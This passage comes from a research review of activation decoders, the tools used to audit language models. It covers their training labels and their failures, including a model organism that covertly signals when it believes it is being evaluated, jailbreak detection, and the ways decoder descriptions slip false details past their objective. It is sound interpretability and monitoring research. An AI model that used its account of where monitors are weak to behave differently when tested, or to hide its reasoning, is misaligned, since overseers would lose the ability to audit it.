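| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Xinjiang camps | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The oracle did at least as well without activations as with them. It started as a copy of Qwen, so it has the same facts in its weights, and a question such as whether the model is hiding information about organ harvesting already names the subject. The language prior is enough to explain these answers. The oracle also distinguished sensitive topics from banal ones every time, which Jakkli and colleagues call a low bar.

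They suggest that training on questions about hidden instructions had loosened the censorship in the oracle itself, a partial "jailbreak". The totals are 7 of 9 without activations and 5 of 9 with them, so the evidence for this is a difference of two answers. Whether or not they are right, an auditor who asked a leading question and got a revealing answer could easily mistake the oracle's own knowledge for a secret found in the target model. The ICML paper recommends a run without activations as a standard check, but reports one only for the censorship experiment.

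### Retrained decoders

Later work has tried retrained decoders on some of the same weaknesses.

Bauer and colleagues' hallucination score, where higher is better, combines four tests, which cover obvious fabrication, confusion about the subject of a problem, missing information and hidden numbers. After an early setback, the score rose from 68.8% to 84.6% as they added their changes. The step from 79% to 85% came from doubling the strength with which activations enter the oracle, which involves no new questions. They also report significant gains on a test that gives the oracle identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. The released oracle had failed at something similar in 53 of 54 cases, so training does seem to improve sensitivity to context.

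The researchers tried to train directly against vague and made-up answers, using a language model to judge which of the oracle's answers were better. The training was unstable, and the judge was poor at telling good answers from bad ones even with written criteria. In another early trial, they trained a model on the same objective but gave it the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this trial only once and don't regard it as strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle would have no advantage over a model that reads the text for monitoring a model's reasoning.

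Decoders confabulate even on the types of question they were trained to answer. For *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao and colleagues retrained both kinds of decoder on about 166,000 short texts, each with one question about its gist and one about a detail. They tested the decoders on 250 harmful requests and 250 one-sentence patient summaries. For each input, the decoder received a single activation from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taken at the last token.

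| Question | Activation Oracle | LatentQA decoder | No text | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of a harmful request | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Patient's main complaint | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Patient's sex | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Patient's age, within two years | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Patient's name, correct | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Patient's name, invented | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

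(The last two columns show how a language model answered with no context and with the full text.)

The decoders recovered much of the gist and almost always the sex, but they made up 90% to 99% of the names. Their training had included questions about details, so unfamiliarity with this type of question is a poor explanation. The name was probably hard to recover from one activation, since the paper's own two-stage method got at most 3% of names right from the same activations. But that method made up only 6% to 10%, because its answering model could detect when the reconstructed text contained no name. The decoders seem to have made up so many names because they never learned to abstain.

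The newest trial tests whether an oracle can detect that a model has recognised it is being tested. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its reply whenever it takes a prompt for an evaluation, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign gives a label for each prompt. They then asked an oracle built on the original model, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?", and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The table gives AUCs for activations taken just before the reasoning starts. The Jacobian Lens translates an activation into words by approximating the layers after it.

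| Test prompts | Oracle | Same model, oracle training switched off | Best probe | Jacobian Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The oracle's median here was only 0.63 even though it had just two answers to choose from, so offering options doesn't guarantee a good result. The 0.63 comes from the best of 18 combinations of layer and question format, selected on these same prompts. The model without oracle training reached 0.58 when its best combination was selected the same way.

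An AUC well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the ranking is reversed. Reversing the untrained model's ranking raises its median AUC from 0.36 to 0.64, as good as the oracle's. On this measure, oracle training corrected the ranking's direction without otherwise improving it. That correction matters in practice because an auditor without labels wouldn't know to reverse the ranking.

Missing training can't fully explain the weak scores, because the probes and the Jacobian Lens were also unreliable. On BBH, the first word of the prompt's instruction predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.97, so a decoder could score well there by recovering the text. The label may also be a poor match for the question. Donnelly and colleagues found that the sign is associated with exam-like formats. It appeared on nearly all prompts from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but on only 5% of those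 from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. If the target model internally represented a prompt as a likely safety test but didn't show the sign, an oracle that correctly reported this would be marked wrong.

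## Labels that do not come from written descriptions of text

The labels in LatentQA and the classification datasets do not depend on what the target model computes. Several groups have instead used measurements of the target model as labels, and others have trained decoders partly or entirely without question–answer pairs.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers call these vectors features, and many of them are active mainly on text about one recognisable theme, such as sports stadiums.

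Karvonen and colleagues made training items using three autoencoders they trained for Qwen3-8B, one for each depth that their oracle reads. Each autoencoder had 65,000 features, about 80 of which were active on an average token.

1. They took the first 20,000 features of each autoencoder and generated an explanation of each one automatically.
2. They scored each explanation with a detection test, which checks whether a judge (here GPT-5 mini) can use it to recognise text that activates the feature. They kept features that scored above 80%, which left about 15,000 per layer, or 45,000 in total.
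3. They turned each explanation into four yes/no questions. For a feature about stadium scenes, the questions might ask whether it is related to sports, stadiums, libraries or hospitals. This gave about 180,000 items.
4. In a separate task that needed no explanations, the oracle had to write out the five passages that activate a feature most strongly.

In both tasks the oracle received the feature's vector in place of an activation.

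Unlike LatentQA's labels, these labels are tied to the target model, because a feature is active on some text and inactive on other text regardless of what anyone expected. A developer can also ask about themes that nobody thought to label. But the questions are still about the subject of a text. The filter removes the roughly one quarter of features that are hard to explain from examples, which may include those an auditor most needs help with. Also, an ordinary activation mixes about 80 features, so training on one feature at a time does not train the decoder to separate them.

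The oracle improved modestly on some held-out classification tasks, which share the yes/no form of the new questions. On the auditing tests it improved very little and sometimes got slightly worse. It became much better at describing features but did not beat the GPT-5 mini baseline. Karvonen and colleagues dropped the data because the benefits didn't justify the extra complexity and the cost of the explanations, which was about $1,000, or roughly two cents for each one kept. That is a small sum for one model, but each new target model would need its own autoencoders and explanations, whereas developers can reuse the LatentQA pairs.

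### Measured effects of changing the model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on the results of experiments. (They are not the Li and colleagues who built PersonaQA.) One of these experiments is activation patching. The target model reads "Paris is the capital of" and predicts "France". The researchers also run it on "Rome is the capital of", copy the activation at one token from the Rome run into the Paris run, and record whether the prediction changes. In symbols, they compare

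$$\mathcal{M}(x) \quad\text{with}\quad \mathcal{M}\big(x;\; h_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x')\big)$$

where *x* is the Paris sentence, *x′* is the Rome sentence, and the arrow means that the second activation replaces the first at layer ℓ and token *t*. In practice they replace a whole block of layers at once. The decoder receives the Paris sentence as text, the position and layers of the change, and the inserted activation. It has to answer whether the prediction changes and, if so, to what. For each position and block, about half of the examples involve a change, so the decoder cannot score well just by learning which positions usually matter.

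A second experiment adds a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and tests whether the target model's answer changes when the line is removed. The decoder receives only text in this experiment, so it learns to predict behaviour without reading activations.

The table gives the share of answers that were entirely correct when the target model was Qwen3-8B.

| Experiment | Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
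|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing an activation | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Removing a hint | 83% | 58% | 9% |

Untrained Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, although it did so in about half.

Labels like these can support questions about causes because the two runs differ in only one respect, so any difference in the output is an effect of that change. They could be used to penalise an answer like the one that attributed an unbiased persona to a "commitment to avoiding stereotypes", for instance if the persona disappears when the instruction is removed.

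However, each label describes only the effect of one replacement in one short factual sentence. If two parts of the model carry the same fact, replacing either one may change nothing, so a label of "unchanged" doesn't mean that the part plays no role. Li, Guo and colleagues also trained a separate decoder for each task, using fixed question templates. We don't know whether training on capital cities would help a decoder explain a refusal.

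They attribute the Qwen copy's lead over Llama to "privileged access", meaning that a model can explain itself better than another model can. A simpler possible explanation on the hint task is that the copy tends to choose the same answers as Qwen, so it can predict the target's answer by working out its own.

The researchers also trained decoders to describe autoencoder features. Llama-3-8B described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, but it improved when the researchers first trained a projection to align the two models' activations. These results suggest that compatible activations account for much of a model's advantage in describing its own features.

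The feature-description decoders also worked on ordinary activations, which they had not been trained on. The score is the correlation between where a direction is active and where another model predicts it will be active, based on the description. The trained decoder scored 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the best of five attempts by an untrained model and 0.39 for copying the description of the most similar training feature.

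This looks more encouraging than Karvonen and colleagues' result with autoencoder features, but the two studies used different target models, question forms and amounts of data. One measured description quality, and the other measured auditing success after adding the features to an already large mixture. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so comparisons across papers are weaker evidence about labels than an experiment that changes the labels and keeps the model, tests and training budget the same.

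### What the target model believes about its user

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder from the research organisation Transluce that answers questions about what a Llama model assumes about its user. Before using a label, the researchers checked whether the target model acts on it.

Choi and colleagues generated system prompts that reveal something about the user, such as exercising a few times each month, and messages whose answer should depend on it, such as a question about how many calories to eat. The target model replied, and GPT-4.1-mini judged what the reply assumed about the user. They kept a conversation only if the most probable assumption matched the system prompt and was more probable with that prompt than without it. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 78,964 of 399,232 conversations passed, about 20%. Some of the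 others failed because the information had little bearing on the message, or because the judge didn't detect it in the reply. Labels based on the system prompt alone would have included all the conversations that failed.

Two language models then wrote questions and answers for the conversations that passed. The wording is still synthetic, but the target model's behaviour determines which labels are kept.

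This makes it possible to train a decoder on what the target model believes rather than on the facts. In PRISM, a collection of real conversations with information about the users, the decoder's answers matched the gender that the target model assumed in its own writing 73% of the time, and the user's actual gender 61% of the time. A probe trained on the users' actual gender was worse than the decoder at predicting the model's assumption. Such labels are available only when the belief shows up in the model's behaviour. For most attributes in PRISM, Choi and colleagues found no question that revealed the model's belief without biasing it.

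The training data are narrow, because every question is about the user. Training covered 74 attributes, such as exercise frequency, with six others held out. On the held-out attributes, the decoder usually did at least about as well as asking the target model directly. It did worse than direct questions on country, occupation and religion in a set of first-person self-descriptions, where each attribute had more than 60 possible values, compared with 3 to 20 for the training attributes. Karvonen and colleagues cite this decoder as one shown to generalise only narrowly. That is a fair description of the tests, but the tests included no questions on other subjects, so they don't show that the decoder would fail on them.

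Choi and colleagues also trained a decoder on the original LatentQA dataset and gave it the same tests. It was close to perfect on the self-descriptions, about as good as their own decoder on PRISM, and slightly worse than theirs on their synthetic conversations. This is surprising, because the published LatentQA questions are about the assistant and none is multiple-choice, while these tests used multiple-choice questions about the user. The decoder could therefore correctly answer questions whose subject and form were missing from its training pairs. However, the self-descriptions are full of stereotypical clues, so recovering the text would often be enough to answer correctly. The specialised data did help on the synthetic conversations, where the decoder didn't receive the system prompt's activations.

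In another comparison, decoders trained on unfiltered conversations were generally no better at identifying beliefs than those trained on filtered ones, and they often got worse as training went on. This is some of the most direct evidence that training on labels that merely follow an instruction harms decoders. But the filter also removes badly written examples, so we can't attribute the whole effect to false labels.

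One experiment by Choi and colleagues rules out the explanation that the decoder only recovers the text. They found 14 neurons that push the target model towards assuming that a user is from France, and strengthened them while the model read messages suggesting another country. The decoder's answer moved towards France roughly in step with the target model's behaviour, although the text stayed the same and training had included no such interventions.

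### Learning from prediction

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) begin training with context prediction alone. They add an encoder bottleneck that reduces each activation to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. The decoder receives the concepts from 16 tokens of web text and predicts the next 16 tokens. After 72 million tokens of this training, they fine-tune the decoder on the user-belief pairs, so the method still relies on written questions and answers.

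Those pairs are only about users, but the decoder could answer other questions. In one test, a user asks for a very large prime number and includes the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether the assistant was using a shortcut, the decoder often mentioned the hint, whereas the target model tended to answer that it had used a clever trick. The hint is in the user's message, so the decoder could have found it by recovering that text from the activations. Another test used jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that the model complies. When the disguise was a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time, and every other method did so less than 30% of the time. For each method and jailbreak, Huang and colleagues reported the result for the best of three question wordings.

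Huang and colleagues also trained a decoder on the same web text and the same pairs but without the bottleneck. It did worse at identifying jailbreaks and concepts injected into the activations, so the training pairs alone don't determine which new questions a decoder can answer. In a separate comparison, they replaced the real next words with the target model's own predicted probabilities. This should reward a decoder for reporting that the model predicts "at dawn" even when the web page continues "at noon". The results were similar but slightly worse, so labels that matched the target model more closely didn't help here.

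Users can also check the decoder's answers against the concepts. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually mentions the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept associated with legal contexts was active in 48 of 50 cases. This is evidence that the activations contain something about the law, but it doesn't establish that legal considerations caused the refusals. When Llama wrongly said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the decoder often mentioned dates. The causal evidence is better in this case, because earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

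### Learning from reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the questions altogether. One model, the verbaliser, writes a description *z* of an activation *h*. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description. Training minimises the average squared error

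$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. Nobody has to know what an activation means, so any text can supply training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that decoders trained on labelled pairs are limited to cases where researchers can obtain the right answer, which makes their training narrow.

Training still starts with written descriptions. An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense, so the researchers first fine-tune it on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The style of these summaries persists through later training.

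The verbaliser always responds to the same prompt, so a user can't ask it questions, such as how uncertain the model is. Its description may not mention that uncertainty, but it can include things that nobody thought to ask about. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text.

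The objective barely penalizes a false detail that has little effect on the reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that reconstructions miss the true activation by 22 degrees on average, while changing one token of a description moves the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees. If both vectors have length 1, the squared error at angle θ is 2(1 − cos θ), or 0.1456 at 22 degrees. A shift of 1.6 degrees at right angles to the existing error raises this to 0.1464, an increase of half a percent. In that paper's tests, the true description always beat descriptions of other activations, but it beat fluent versions containing false claims only 56% to 64% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often get the theme right and the specifics wrong, such as naming a king the text never mentions.

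More training doesn't help with every question. Bazzani and Mossing tracked their test scores over 500 training steps, and all of the scores improved during the first 100. After that, the descriptions kept improving at revealing secret words and injected concepts but got worse at naming the technique behind a maths answer and the period of a book, even though reconstruction improved throughout. One explanation is that training replaces information that contributes little to reconstruction with information that contributes more.

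Scores on a test about causes stayed flat after the early gains. Qwen3-8B saw 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked, and a judge had to decide from the decoder's description whether the mark had caused Qwen's mistake. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They cite later work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several activation-based methods predicted whether a prompt edit would change a model's behaviour no better than reading the transcript did. Labels from interventions can teach a decoder to predict such effects, as they did for the "Hint: A" questions. But if Bazzani and Mossing are right, the decoder may be relying on knowledge of how the model behaves rather than on information in its activations.

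### The proposed remedies so far

Karvonen and colleagues end their paper by listing ways to improve the training data. Researchers have since tried most of them in some form.

| Proposal | Trials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by the target model | Bauer and colleagues replaced web text with the target model's reasoning | A small gain |
| More question types | Bauer and colleagues added questions about reasoning; Li, Guo and colleagues used effects of interventions; Choi and colleagues used beliefs about users | Gains on related tests, but no decoder trained on all three |
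| More training without labels | Huang and colleagues trained on up to 144 million tokens | Steady gains in prediction; the concepts' interpretability levelled off at around 100 million |
| Reinforcement learning | Bauer and colleagues used a judge's preferences; Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims | Unstable in the first case, fewer false claims in the second |
| Conversations of several turns with the decoder | None in these studies | Unknown |

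Some of this work predates the list or appeared at about the same time, and only part of it used Activation Oracles.

In the trial by Bazzani and Mossing, a language model rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised claims that it contradicted. Fifty extra training steps with this reward made the descriptions substantially more accurate but lost some sensitivity to injected concepts. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Vague claims are hard to contradict, so rewarding accuracy can encourage the same vagueness as vague labels do. The reward also applies only to claims that a judge can check against the text, which excludes most claims about the target model's own reasoning.
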